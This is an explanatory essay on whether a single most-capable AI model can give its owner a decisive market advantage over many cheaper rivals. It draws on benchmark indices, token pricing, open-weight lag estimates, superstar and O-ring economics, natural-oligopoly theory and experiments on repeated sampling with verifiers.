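# One highly capable AI system against many weaker ones in economic competition

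## The question and the terms it needs

The central question is whether owning the most capable AI model gives a company a decisive advantage over many rivals with weaker ones, after accounting for price, distribution, data, domain knowledge and trust. The models are mostly large language models, programs that take in text and often images and produce text, computer code or actions on a computer. Companies usually charge for them by the token, a piece of text about the size of a short word.

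Claude Fable 5.2 is a clear example of the situation in late 2026. The American company Anthropic released it on 9 November at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). It scores 65 on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models and tracks their prices, against a median of 40 for comparable models. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* ranks it first of 74 models for intelligence and lists it as the most expensive of 73, at $26.54 per test task. The median prices are $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. These medians exclude the cheapest rivals because Artificial Analysis compares a model in this price class only with others above $1 per million tokens.

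### Gap, price and number of rivals

That contrast involves three quantities: how much better the top model is, how much more it costs, and how many alternatives a buyer has. These don't necessarily move together, and a smaller capability gap can come with a larger discount. In September 2026 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and advocates open technology, compared models on an earlier version of the same index in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). The best open model scored three points below the closed leader and cost 60% as much. It scored two points below Claude Fable 5, an older Anthropic model, and cost 30% as much.

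Buyers care about the cost of a finished job, and the ratio between two models' costs per job can differ a lot from the ratio between their list prices. Fable 5.2's list price is four times the median. It also produced 275 million tokens of output on the index's tasks, while the median model produced 72.8 million. Its output alone therefore cost $11,000, compared with about $730 for a model at the median in both price and output length, a ratio of fifteen to one.

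The number of rivals depends on what one counts. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, counted 253 distinct models on sale in January 2025 and 651 that December. Over the same year, the number of companies creating models rose from 43 to 85, and the number running models for customers rose from 27 to 90. Neither the 651 models nor the 90 companies running them are a count of independent challengers to the leader, because one creator may have many models on sale and more than 20 companies may sell access to the same one. Competition among those sellers lowers the model's price but does not bring it closer to the frontier, the highest capability available at the time.

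### What companies sell, and what else buyers need

Most business use of models runs through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send requests to a model and receive answers. The seller charges for the amount of both input and output. Output costs more because the model has to generate it step by step, and sellers also bill for the "reasoning" tokens that many recent models produce as intermediate working before an answer. Text that a customer sends repeatedly, such as standing instructions, is much cheaper after the first time because the seller can store the processed version.

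A model's weights are the numbers that training produces and that determine its behaviour. What a customer can buy, and from whom, depends on who holds them. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their leading models private, so buyers can reach those models only through the creator or through cloud companies under contract with it. Other creators, including DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China, publish their weights. Anyone can download and run these open-weight models, which is why so many companies can sell the same one. Aggregators such as OpenRouter give access to hundreds of models through a single connection. This lowers switching costs (the money, time and risk involved in changing supplier) and makes it easier to use several suppliers at once, which economists call multi-homing.

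Capability and price do not fully explain which models buyers choose. Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models were about 90% cheaper than closed models of the same measured intelligence, yet accounted for less than 30% of tokens in their 2025 data. Non-intelligence inputs may explain the difference: distribution (an existing route to customers), data, knowledge of a particular trade, trust, capital and computing capacity. Many of these are complements to capability, in the economist's sense that each raises the value of the other and a shortage of one limits what the other can do. For example, a hospital that cannot legally send patient records to a model gets nothing from that model's better reasoning about them.

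A 2026 developer survey by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData suggests the same. Inadequate model performance came near the bottom of the list of challenges, named by 17% of about 1,400 respondents, compared with 27% for the cost of infrastructure and 26% for security, privacy or compliance. Mozilla has an interest in finding that open models are good enough, and developers who gave up on a weak model early may have had little to report about deploying it.

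### Three contests

"Competition" between strong and weak AI can mean different things. Companies that build models compete to sell them, and most of the available market data concern this contest but cover only part of it. For example, Demirer and colleagues studied API use by businesses but left out consumer chat services and software that firms buy by the seat.

The customers also compete, but with one another. A law firm that adopts a better model gains on other law firms only until they adopt it too, and any of them can rent Fable 5.2 at the same list price. The seller could therefore have a large, profitable lead even if no customer gets ahead of another. This changes if the owner keeps its best system to itself or sells it selectively. Anthropic already does a little of this for safety reasons. Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 without Fable's strong safeguards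 on cybersecurity and biology, and Anthropic makes it available to organisations that apply and qualify. A security company with access to Mythos has a model that a competitor without access cannot simply buy.

AI agents, models that act for someone over many steps, may also deal with each other, as when one sells a used car and another buys it. Here the capability gap matters within a single transaction. Tokens may cost very little compared with the sum at stake, and the number of rivals matters mainly because it gives each side someone else to deal with.

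A result in one of these contests may be weak evidence about the others. A strong agent might negotiate better prices against a weak one, but its maker may still fail to win customers if they find the agent too expensive for ordinary purchases. A company could also sell most of the world's tokens without any of its customers earning an unusual profit.

### How an index measures capability

Capability means how well a model performs across tasks. Researchers estimate it with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a rule for scoring the answers. Each benchmark eventually stops being useful for comparing good models, because they all score near 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, avoids this problem by combining old and new benchmarks into one scale. It uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*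 (2025) describes the underlying method.

The method adapts item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who sat different exams. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out, each model has one unknown number, its capability C, and each benchmark has two, a difficulty D and a slope α. They combine to give the score one should expect:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

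A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how fast the score rises with capability around that point. A statistical fit estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the observed scores. Not every model has to be run on every benchmark. If some models have taken both an old, easy test and a new, hard one, their results place the two tests on the same scale, along with the models that took only one. The fit gives a range of plausible values for each capability, and Epoch publishes the average with a 90% interval.

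Epoch fixed the scale by convention, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from 2025, at 150. How much a one-point increase improves performance depends on the task. Epoch illustrates this with two benchmarks of equal difficulty (145.4) but different slopes: WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
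|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

The same ten points add 20 percentage points on one test and 47 on the other. Neither gain translates into money at a fixed rate, because much work requires a minimum level of capability. A better model adds little if a cheap one already does the job, and the best model's lead may be worth nothing for a job it still can't do well enough.

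Both situations were common in November 2026. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz praised the new model for long, difficult or complex tasks, but thought it not appreciably better than Anthropic's own Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes. SemiAnalysis built a benchmark around fields where it expects frontier models to matter most, such as chip design and quantitative trading, partly because many tasks "already can't justify paying for Fable 5.2" (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*). Hong (2026) found the other situation in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's own office. None of them, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

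A lead is therefore valuable for work that falls between those two thresholds. Mozilla estimated this range using data from METR, a non-profit that measures how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete half the time. It estimated that both open and closed models could handle tasks under eight hours and neither could handle tasks over twelve, so the closed models' lead covered the tasks in between. These cutoffs are too sharp, since success rates fall gradually, and the closed model in the calculation, Claude Opus 4.6, has successors. But the range is a better guide to the value of a lead than the number of points.

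### The gaps in late 2026

The margins between the top systems are small. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026 reported a record ECI score of 174 for Fable 5.2, five points above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Within a week, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly matched Fable 5.2. These are the two leaders Hong tested.

A single score also hides differences between fields. Before those releases, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put GPT-6 Astra at 166 overall and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Astra scored a record 170 on mathematics benchmarks but trailed on software engineering, 164 to 167. Its overall score later rose to 169, probably because Epoch refits the whole index as new results arrive. That three-point revision is larger than Astra's original two-point lead over Fable 5.1.

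Open-weight models trail the closed frontier by some months. Epoch AI's most recent general estimate, from 29 May 2026, is an average lag of four months since January, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which it compares to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its October 2025 estimate was about three months. The lag is longer in some fields. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports about seven months on a test of spatial reasoning with furniture assembly. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from October 2026, found that the best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier.

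*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives a newer figure using a different index, one from Artificial Analysis. On 3 December, Fable 5.2 led that index with 368 points. The best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337, which Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights, and it grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open model. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

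These estimates may understate the lag. Epoch AI cites some evidence that the makers of open models tune them more aggressively to benchmarks, which would inflate their scores, and Raschka notes that laboratories may reach a given level privately before they release a model. Converting a lag into practical terms is harder still. When the ECI began, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the task length that METR measures. At that rate, an eight-point gap would mean tasks about three times as long. Mozilla's fit to the METR data gives a similar lag to Epoch's, 4.4 months, but tasks only 1.74 times as long.

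### Decisive advantage

A company has a decisive advantage, in the market sense, when its lead is so large and durable that its rivals together can no longer contest the market. Having the best model or the largest market share (a supplier's part of some stated total, such as revenue or tokens) is not enough. A leader might double its prices or go half a year without a good release. If customers can then leave, and other suppliers have the models and computing capacity to take them, the advantage was not decisive. Rivals can contest the market together even if none of them matches the leader overall, for example if one undercuts it on routine work and another beats it at mathematics.

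No company has led in AI for long so far. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones*, from the spring of 2026, describes OpenAI, then Google, then Anthropic each looking like the leader within about half a year. Several business customers told Axios that they were avoiding long commitments to any one model so that they could switch. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic worried more about a single laboratory becoming dominant than about picking the wrong one. This turnover is evidence against a decisive advantage up to now, but it does not rule out a later one, and there are serious arguments that a lead in AI could compound.

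In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses a similar phrase, "decisive strategic advantage", to mean enough superiority, in technology and other respects, to achieve world domination. A company could shut every competitor out of the market for AI models without having this kind of advantage, because it would still answer to courts, tax authorities and armies. Conversely, a developer that kept a far superior system for its own use might come close to a decisive strategic advantage without selling anything, and market data would not show it.

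## When economic theory favours the best system over many weaker ones

In some markets, a small lead in quality brings a large lead in income. The best-known economic account of these markets is Sherwin Rosen's "The Economics of Superstars" (1981), which he wrote with musicians, comedians and textbook authors in mind. According to Adler's *Stardom and Talent* (2005), Rosen held that stars are more talented than their less successful rivals, but that the differences in success are far greater than the differences in talent.

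### Superstars

In Rosen's explanation, weaker suppliers are poor substitutes for better ones, because several mediocre concerts don't add up to one great one. A single supplier can also serve a large market cheaply, as a singer does by making a recording.

Suppose that for each unit a buyer pays a price p and also gives up a fixed amount s, such as the value of an evening. If the unit has quality z, the full cost per unit of quality is (p + s)/z. Competition brings this to the same level, v, for every seller, so a seller of quality z can charge

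p = vz − s

Let v = 1 and s = 0.5. A seller of quality 1 charges 0.50 and a seller of quality 1.1 charges 0.60, so 10% more quality earns a 20% higher price. The better seller also sells more, because the higher price covers the cost of expanding further. If the cost of an extra unit rises in proportion to output, the better seller sells 20% more and takes in 44% more revenue. If doubling output raises that cost by only 7%, the better seller sells about six times as much and takes in 7.4 times the revenue. Most of the superstar effect therefore comes from being able to expand output with little increase in the cost of an extra unit. *Substitution and superstars* (Perri, 2014) similarly argues that Rosen's model doesn't need imperfect substitutes, since the more talented earn disproportionately more by producing more. Even with s = 0, if the cost of an extra unit rises in proportion to output,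 the better seller's price and output are each 10% higher and its revenue is 21% higher.

For an AI model, s is mostly the time a person spends writing the request, waiting and checking the result. Suppose a strong model costs $15 per job and a weak one costs $1, roughly the ratio between Fable 5.2's output bill and the median model's, and the strong model's work is 25% better. If a job takes no human time, the weak model gives far more quality per dollar. The strong model becomes the better buy once each job takes more than $55 of somebody's time. Rosen's first condition therefore fits a lawyer reviewing a contract better than a program that sorts a million support tickets overnight.

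The second condition holds only in part. Copying a model's weights costs almost nothing, as with a singer's recording, but unlike a recording, a model uses computing time for every answer, and a larger model costs proportionally more to run. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (Hao and Merrill, 2026) uses the standard approximations that training a model with n parameters on d tokens takes 6nd arithmetic operations and processing t tokens for customers takes 2nt. Serving customers therefore uses as much computation as training did once t reaches 3d, or three tokens processed for each token of training data.

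Computing capacity is limited too. The cost of an extra token may be nearly constant while some chips are idle, but once all are busy the seller has to rent more, slow the service, turn customers away or raise the price. A leader that raises its price keeps the most valuable jobs and loses the rest to rivals. This can be very profitable, but it limits the leader's market share while the shortage lasts. If rivals are short of chips as well, prices can stay high across the market, which helps weaker sellers more than it helps their customers.

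Adler disputes Rosen's premise that stars owe their position to greater talent. In Adler's theory, stars can emerge even among equally talented artists, because people enjoy an artist more when they know their work and can discuss it with others. Something similar could happen with AI if developers share tools and advice for whichever model most of them already use. The market would then concentrate, though not necessarily around the most capable model.

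### When every step must succeed

Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, gives a different reason why small differences in quality matter. The name comes from the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of other components. Kremer considers a product that takes n tasks, and defines the quality q of a worker as the share of the product's value that survives, on average, when that worker does a task. A q of 0.95 can mean a 5% chance of ruining the product or a certain 5% loss of value. Leaving out capital, expected output is

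E(y) = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ × nB

where B is output per worker if everyone performs perfectly. Because the qualities multiply, one poor step lowers the value of all the others. Kremer also assumes that quantity cannot replace quality within a chain: two mediocre chefs do not make one good one.

If each q is a probability of success, a system that succeeds at 99% of steps completes a ten-step chain 90% of the time, while one that succeeds at 95% completes it only 60% of the time. The gap widens as the chain grows. The last column shows the 95% system when each failed step is detected and gets one fresh attempt.

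| Steps | 99% per step | 95% per step | 95% per step, one retry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 60% | 98% |
| 50 | 61% | 8% | 88% |
| 100 | 37% | 0.6% | 78% |

A long task for an AI agent is a chain of steps in which one failure can ruin the result, so a modest lead in reliability can decide whether the agent is usable at all. But retrying each failed step once raises a 95% success rate per step to 99.75%, which can put a weaker system ahead of a stronger one that doesn't retry, with only about 5% more attempts. This requires a verifier, which is a test, program or person that can tell correct outputs from wrong ones. The second attempt must also be independent of the first, which is doubtful when the same model is likely to misread the same instruction twice. The stronger system can use the verifier to retry as well, but it has much less to gain.

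Kremer's model also predicts that firms with better staff should bid more for a better worker or AI model. Raising one step's success rate from 95% to 99% adds 3.7 percentage points to the success rate of a ten-step chain if the other steps are at 99%, and 2.5 points if they are at 95%. In Kremer's equilibrium, workers of equal skill end up in the same firms, which raises total output. Ten 99% workers and ten 95% workers produce about 2% more in two teams sorted by skill than in two evenly mixed teams.

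The prediction changes when tasks happen in sequence and workers can catch a mistake before anyone wastes more effort on it. The best workers then belong in the later stages, where a mistake destroys more valuable work. In Kremer's example, Rembrandt's assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure before he did the face and hands. Raising reliability by four percentage points is worth four cents when the work at stake is worth $1, and $4 when it is worth $100. A company might therefore use a cheap model for drafting and an expensive one for the final revision, which would leave both suppliers in business.

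Many jobs are not O-ring jobs. *O-ring and foolproof sectors* (Collins, 2013) describes an extension by the economist Garett Jones that adds a "foolproof" sector to Kremer's fragile one. In the foolproof sector, a larger number of less skilled workers can replace a few skilled ones. Labelling photographs is much closer to that sector than designing a chip is.

### Intelligence as one input among several

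The opposing case starts from the other things that work requires. A standard way to write it is the CES function, short for "constant elasticity of substitution":

Y = [a·I^r + (1 − a)·X^r]^(1/r)

Y is output, I is the amount of intelligence, and X is everything else, such as data, equipment, permission and customers. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much intelligence counts. The exponent r sets how easily one input can replace the other, and economists usually convert it into the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − r). The inputs are complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1.

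If a = 0.5, X stays at 1 and I starts at 1, output also starts at 1. With σ = 0.5, r is −1, and a tenfold rise in intelligence raises output to 1/(0.5/10 + 0.5), or about 1.8. As intelligence grows without limit, the first term in the denominator shrinks to zero and output approaches 1/0.5 = 2. With σ = 2, r is 0.5, and the same tenfold rise raises output to (0.5·√10 + 0.5)², or about 4.3.

| Elasticity σ | Output at 10 times the intelligence | At 100 times | Ceiling |
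|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | none |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | none |

The elasticity σ can also determine which of two firms produces more. Suppose one firm has intelligence I = 10 and other inputs X = 1, while a rival has half the intelligence but 50% more of everything else. With σ = 0.5, the rival produces more, 2.3 against 1.8. With σ = 2, the smarter firm produces more, 4.3 against 3.0. At σ = 0.5, doubling the first firm's intelligence would raise its output by 5%, while doubling X would raise it by 83%.

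Strong complements exist in AI itself. Hao and Merrill calculate an elasticity of about 0.76 between model size and training data in a widely used formula for how models improve with scale, so a developer gains most by increasing both together. That figure applies to building models, not to production in, say, a hospital or a bank. *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars* applies the idea of complements to whole economies, combining weak links in production with superstar effects to explain why income per person in the richest countries is more than 50 times that in the poorest.

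The CES example has limits too. "Tenfold intelligence" has no counterpart on the Epoch Capabilities Index, because the index has an arbitrary zero and twice the score does not mean twice as much of anything. The function also treats intelligence as an amount that can be added up, so ten small systems could equal one large one, which Kremer rules out within a chain. Finally, X need not stay fixed, because a capable system may help its owner collect data or build equipment. Over several years, that could matter more than the output the system adds today.

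### Why weaker products survive

*Natural Oligopolies* (Shaked and Sutton, 1983) distinguishes two ways products can differ, based on what buyers would choose if prices were equal. Products are vertically differentiated if everyone would choose the higher-quality one, and horizontally differentiated if buyers would disagree. AI models differ in both ways. Almost anyone would take Fable 5.2 over a small model from 2024 at the same price, but a mathematician and a software engineer might reasonably have disagreed about whether to choose GPT-6 Astra or Fable 5.1.

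Horizontal differences leave room for many sellers, each offering something close to what some group of buyers wants. With vertical differences, a weaker product needs a lower price to sell. *On the Nature of Competition with Differentiated Products* (Gabszewicz and Thisse, 1986) describes its buyers as people with lower incomes or less intense preferences. It is less clear how many such products can survive, since the better sellers can cut their prices too.

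*Relaxing Price Competition Through Product Differentiation* (Shaked and Sutton, 1982) models a simple market in which only the firms with the best products survive. A buyer with income t who pays price p for a product of quality u gets a benefit of u × (t − p), so richer buyers will pay more for quality. Incomes are spread evenly between a minimum and a maximum, each buyer takes at most one unit, and production costs nothing. Each firm chooses the price that maximises its profit given the others' prices. The firm with the best product then always sets a price low enough to attract every buyer with at least half the maximum income. The second-best firm attracts every remaining buyer with at least a quarter of the maximum, and so on. A third firm could sell only to buyers with less than a quarter of the maximum income, so if the poorest buyer has more than that, it has no customers even at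 a price of zero. When the richest buyer has between two and four times the income of the poorest, exactly two firms survive.

If buyers' incomes range from 1 to 3 and one of two competing products is 25% higher in quality, the better product costs four times as much in equilibrium, yet it wins 83% of the buyers and takes in 20 times the revenue. If the quality gap doubles to 50%, both firms earn more, because their products are less close substitutes and neither firm has to cut its price as much. The weaker seller may therefore benefit when the leader improves. It would be worse off if it caught up completely, since competition between identical products would drive prices down to cost.

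Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sell models near the frontier, which is one more firm than the example allows. Several of the example's assumptions are wrong for AI. Costs are not zero, capacity is limited and the leading models have different strengths. Customers also buy for many jobs and can use a different model for each, so it is better to treat each job as a separate buyer. Some jobs are worth a fraction of a cent and others thousands of dollars. The same halving argument gives a maximum of ten sellers if the most valuable job is worth 1,000 times the least valuable, and 20 if it is worth a million times as much. The actual number may be much smaller.

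The 1983 paper adds production costs. The number of firms that can survive then depends on whether all buyers would rank the products in the same order if each product sold for what one more unit costs to make. If they would, only a limited number of firms can charge more than that cost, however large the market becomes. Shaked and Sutton call this a natural oligopoly. If they would not, any number of firms can survive. *Product Differentiation and Industrial Structure* (1987) applies the idea to how advertising and research relate to industry concentration.

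To illustrate the cost condition, suppose two models have qualities of 1 and 1.25, and the weaker one costs $1 per job. If the better one costs $1.20 and both are priced at cost, every buyer with more than $2 to spend on the job prefers it. If it costs $4, only buyers with more than $16 do. In a market where budgets run from $5 to $50, the first case tends towards a natural oligopoly, while the second leaves room for cheaper models.

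Shaked and Sutton expect natural oligopolies where improving quality mainly requires research and development, a fixed cost, and adds little to the cost of each unit. Training a frontier model fits that description, but running it may not, because larger models and longer reasoning both raise the cost of an answer. List prices don't reveal that cost because they include the seller's margin. Shaked and Sutton also assume that unit costs do not depend on output, which does not hold when chips are scarce. Lahmandi-Ayed (2000) extended the theory to cases where marginal cost rises or falls with output.

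A natural oligopoly can still include many small sellers. Shaked and Sutton show that a few firms can sell distinct, better products at a profit while any number of others sell one identical, lower-quality product at cost. This looks a lot like the present market, in which a few closed models are better than an open-weight model sold by more than 20 companies. In their theory, nobody buys a product worse than the one sold at cost. A new open-weight release is therefore most dangerous to companies whose models are slightly weaker, while the leader loses some pricing power but keeps its best customers.

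### How sellers of language models set price and quality

Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin (2025), in *The Economics of Large Language Models*, model a single AI seller whose customers have many tasks of different value. The seller cannot see those values. Under one common form of production function, though, a single number summarises each customer's whole list of tasks, and all customers with the same number buy the same package. The seller can then offer a menu of plans, each with an upfront fee and a price per token, and let customers choose among them.

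In the worked example, the largest customers pay a big fee and then buy tokens at cost, while customers halfway up the scale pay a smaller fee and twice the cost per token. The seller offers nothing to customers in the bottom third of the scale, who make up 56% of all customers under the distribution the example assumes. Serving them would require a cheap plan that more valuable customers would also choose, and the seller would lose more on those valuable customers than it gained from the new ones. A company with no rivals would therefore leave over half the potential customers, though a much smaller part of the value, for others to serve.

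The revised version, *Menu Pricing of Large Language Models*, adds open-source competitors. In *How should AI be priced?* (2026), a Toulouse School of Economics interview, Smolin explains that customers who place a low value on AI switch to the cheap alternative, while those who place a high value on it stay with the premium model. The premium seller cuts prices for those in between, who might otherwise leave or split their spending. Smolin also thinks the simple per-token prices for developers suggest that companies are currently putting growth ahead of profit. If so, the leaders could use more market power than today's prices show.

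Open models can hold prices down even when few people switch to them. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) cites industry reports that describe API prices in China as "anchored by DeepSeek" since early 2025, even for customers who never switched to it. The low share of open-weight models in token use is therefore weak evidence that they put little pressure on the leader. The same paper predicts that as tokens get cheaper, profits will move to what is built around the model, such as a system's stored memory of a customer's work, which is hard to transfer to another supplier.

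The quality of a model is not entirely fixed either, because a seller can let the same weights reason for longer. *Keep, Customize, or Exit* (Gundogan, Turkmen and Bastopcu, 2026) models a provider that sets the token price and a default amount of reasoning, which users can accept, change or reject by leaving. Longer reasoning can improve accuracy, but it costs more and takes longer. The default affects how much reasoning users get only if they value the convenience of not choosing. A weaker model set to reason for a long time may therefore compete directly with a stronger one that answers quickly, and the two are harder to rank than their index scores suggest.

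The model provider's profit also depends on competition among its customers. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) considers competing firms that buy access to a model and adapt it with their own data. Stronger competition on quality always raises the provider's profit. Stronger competition on price raises it in some cases, but lowers it when competition on quality is already intense, partly because the firms then buy less adaptation.

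Hao and Merrill examine how much spending on quality is profitable. In their model, each buyer has a minimum quality below which the AI is useless, and the highest price that can be charged for a token is proportional to the number of buyers whose minimum the AI meets. The parameter γ (gamma) describes how those minimums are distributed. At γ = −1, the top price rises linearly with quality, and higher values of γ mean diminishing returns. At γ = 0, their rough starting assumption, doubling quality from 10 to 20 raises the top price by 30%, and current spending on training is above the most profitable level. Spending at the current pace would be optimal if γ were about −0.77, where the same doubling raises the top price by 85%.

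One reading is that AI companies expect demand to keep rising almost in proportion to quality. But Hao and Merrill assume a monopolist limited by computing power rather than data. A company with rivals may overspend by their model's standard to avoid falling behind, and it may also be wrong about demand.

### What to measure

Each model fits some markets, and the choice between them depends on quantities that can in principle be measured.

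| Quantity | Favours the best system | Favours many weaker ones |
|---|---|---|
| Response of a model's share to capability (θ) and to price (λ) | High θ, low λ | Low θ, high λ |
| Cost of serving one more job | Rises slowly with quality, with capacity to spare | Rises steeply with quality, or capacity is short |
| Range of job values | Narrow | Wide |
| Elasticity between intelligence and other inputs (σ) | Above 1 | Below 1 |
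| Errors | Hard to detect, or repeated on every attempt | Easy to detect and independent |

The first row needs market data in which prices and capabilities change at different times, because otherwise it is impossible to tell whether buyers came for the better model or the lower price. The second row needs the sellers' own accounts.

The elasticity is hard to estimate from ordinary business records because of the sorting Kremer describes. If firms with the best staff and data also buy the best models, a simple comparison will credit the model with results that come partly from the staff and data. An experiment could avoid this by randomly assigning stronger and weaker models to similar teams and separately varying their access to data or expert help. If the stronger model adds much more when the team also has good data, the two are probably complements in that kind of work. To study errors,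 researchers can run the same model repeatedly on the same task and count how often it fails in the same way and how often a checker notices.

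## Experiments on one strong model against many attempts by weaker ones

A cheap model can attempt a task many times for the price of one attempt by an expensive model. This makes up for lower capability only if the cheap model sometimes succeeds and there is a way to tell its successes from its failures.

### A worked example

Suppose a strong model solves 60% of tasks at $1 a try, and a weak one solves 15% at 2.5 cents, so a dollar buys 40 weak tries. In repeated sampling, the weak model answers the same request many times, with some randomness in its word choice so that the answers differ. A verifier checks each answer, and the user keeps the first one that passes. If every try has an independent 15% chance of success, the chance that all 40 fail is 0.85⁴⁰, or about 0.15%, so the weak model solves over 99% of tasks. Because the user can stop at the first success, the average cost is about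 17 cents per task.

The user can also sample the strong model many times. Two tries solve 84% of tasks and five solve 99%. The number of weak tries that match one strong try is

k = ln(1 − 0.60) / ln(1 − 0.15) ≈ 5.6

Under these assumptions, the ratio is the same at any budget, with one strong try worth about 5.6 weak ones and two worth 11.3. Since 5.6 weak tries cost 14 cents, matching the strong model with the weak one always costs about a seventh as much as using the strong model.

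This result depends heavily on its assumptions. Without a verifier, the user can't tell which of the 40 answers is right, and picking one at random gives 15% again. Tasks also differ in difficulty. If half of them are beyond the weak model and it has a 30% chance per try on each of the others, its average on a single try is still 15%, but repeated tries can't raise its success rate above 50%, which is below the strong model's 60%. It takes about 6.5 tries to reach 45% and 11 to reach 49%.

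### Repeated sampling in practice

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured the coverage of models that are now old. Coverage is the share of problems for which at least one attempt is correct. One test used SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real problems in open-source software that a model must fix by editing the code. The open-weight model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of them with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time, which combined GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fixed 43%.

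If each try had an independent 15.9% chance of fixing any given problem, five tries would fix 58% of the problems and 250 would fix practically all of them. The actual figures were 30% and 56%, which suggests that the model could fix some problems easily and others rarely or never.

Five DeepSeek attempts at each problem cost $10.80 in total and fixed 29.6% of the problems. One attempt at each by Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $51 in total and fixed 26.7%. At 250 attempts, DeepSeek cost about $1.80 per problem, which would have paid for ten attempts by Claude, but the comparison gave Claude only one. On other tasks, Brown and colleagues repeatedly sampled both the 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. For the same amount of computation, the smaller model always had higher coverage on mathematical word problems and formal proofs, while the larger model almost always did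 better on competitive programming.

### Imperfect verifiers

On SWE-bench Lite, the same tests were used to select a successful attempt and to grade it. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) instead sampled models on short programming problems, selected the programs that passed the standard tests, and graded those with a much more thorough set. Weaker models produced more false positives, meaning wrong programs that passed the standard tests. One program was supposed to pick out the positive numbers in a list, but it turned decimals into whole numbers. The standard tests missed this because they contained only whole numbers.

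More sampling does not help here, because it produces more false positives along with more correct answers. If a model is right with probability p on each try, and the verifier passes every correct answer and a share f of wrong ones, the accuracy of the answers that pass is

p / (p + (1 − p)f)

In the worked example, a verifier that passes 20% of wrong answers limits the weak model to 47% accuracy, even with unlimited tries. This is worse than a single unchecked answer from the strong model, and the same verifier would raise the strong model to 88%. The weak model can match the strong model's single try only if the verifier passes less than about 12% of wrong answers. Stroebl and colleagues found several models that could not match one attempt by GPT-4o at any budget.

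They also weighed the harm from wrong programs against the benefit of right ones. When a wrong program did four times as much harm as a right one did good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models in the main comparison, even if computing was free. Later attempts are riskier because the model has usually solved the easy problems by then, so an answer that passes late is more likely to be a false positive. This objection applies to software tests that check few cases and to models acting as judges, but not to a proof checker, which accepts only valid proofs.

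A newer experiment chose among attempts more realistically, using a selector that never saw the final tests. In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, on the 500 software problems of SWE-bench Verified. One attempt solved 67.0% of the problems, and at least one of eight attempts was correct on 79.0%. The selector rejected doubtful solutions, then compared the rest in pairs. It reached 76.4%, which was most of the possible gain.

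Sixteen attempts raised the ceiling only to 79.2%. Of the problems the system still missed, 89% had no correct solution among the eight attempts, so a better selector could not have helped on those. Sunkaraneni and colleagues use the term "blind spots" for problems a model has no chance of solving, like the impossible half of the tasks in the worked example.

The savings were also small. With a cheaper version of the selector, the system solved 75.5% at $0.97 per problem, while a published result for the larger Claude Opus 4.5 was 76.4% at $1.05. The two runs had different settings, so the comparison is rough, but the discount was much smaller than in the 2024 experiment.

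### Voting and correlated errors

Many tasks have no tests. One alternative is majority voting, where the model answers many times and the user keeps the most common answer. A correct answer that appears only 15% of the time can still win if the wrong answers are scattered. But if one wrong answer appears 20% of the time, more votes make it more likely to beat the correct one.

Voting therefore stops improving early. On a set of mathematics problems, Brown and colleagues found that coverage for the small Llama 3 model rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. The best result from voting or automatic scoring rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%, because these methods often failed to select a correct answer when the model had produced one.

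Asking a model to criticise its own work may be no better than simple voting. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) compared seven methods with voting, using the same number of tokens and models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. None beat voting. Methods that had the model assess or rewrite its own answer did worse than voting in all twelve comparisons, although small models may be unusually poor judges of their own work.

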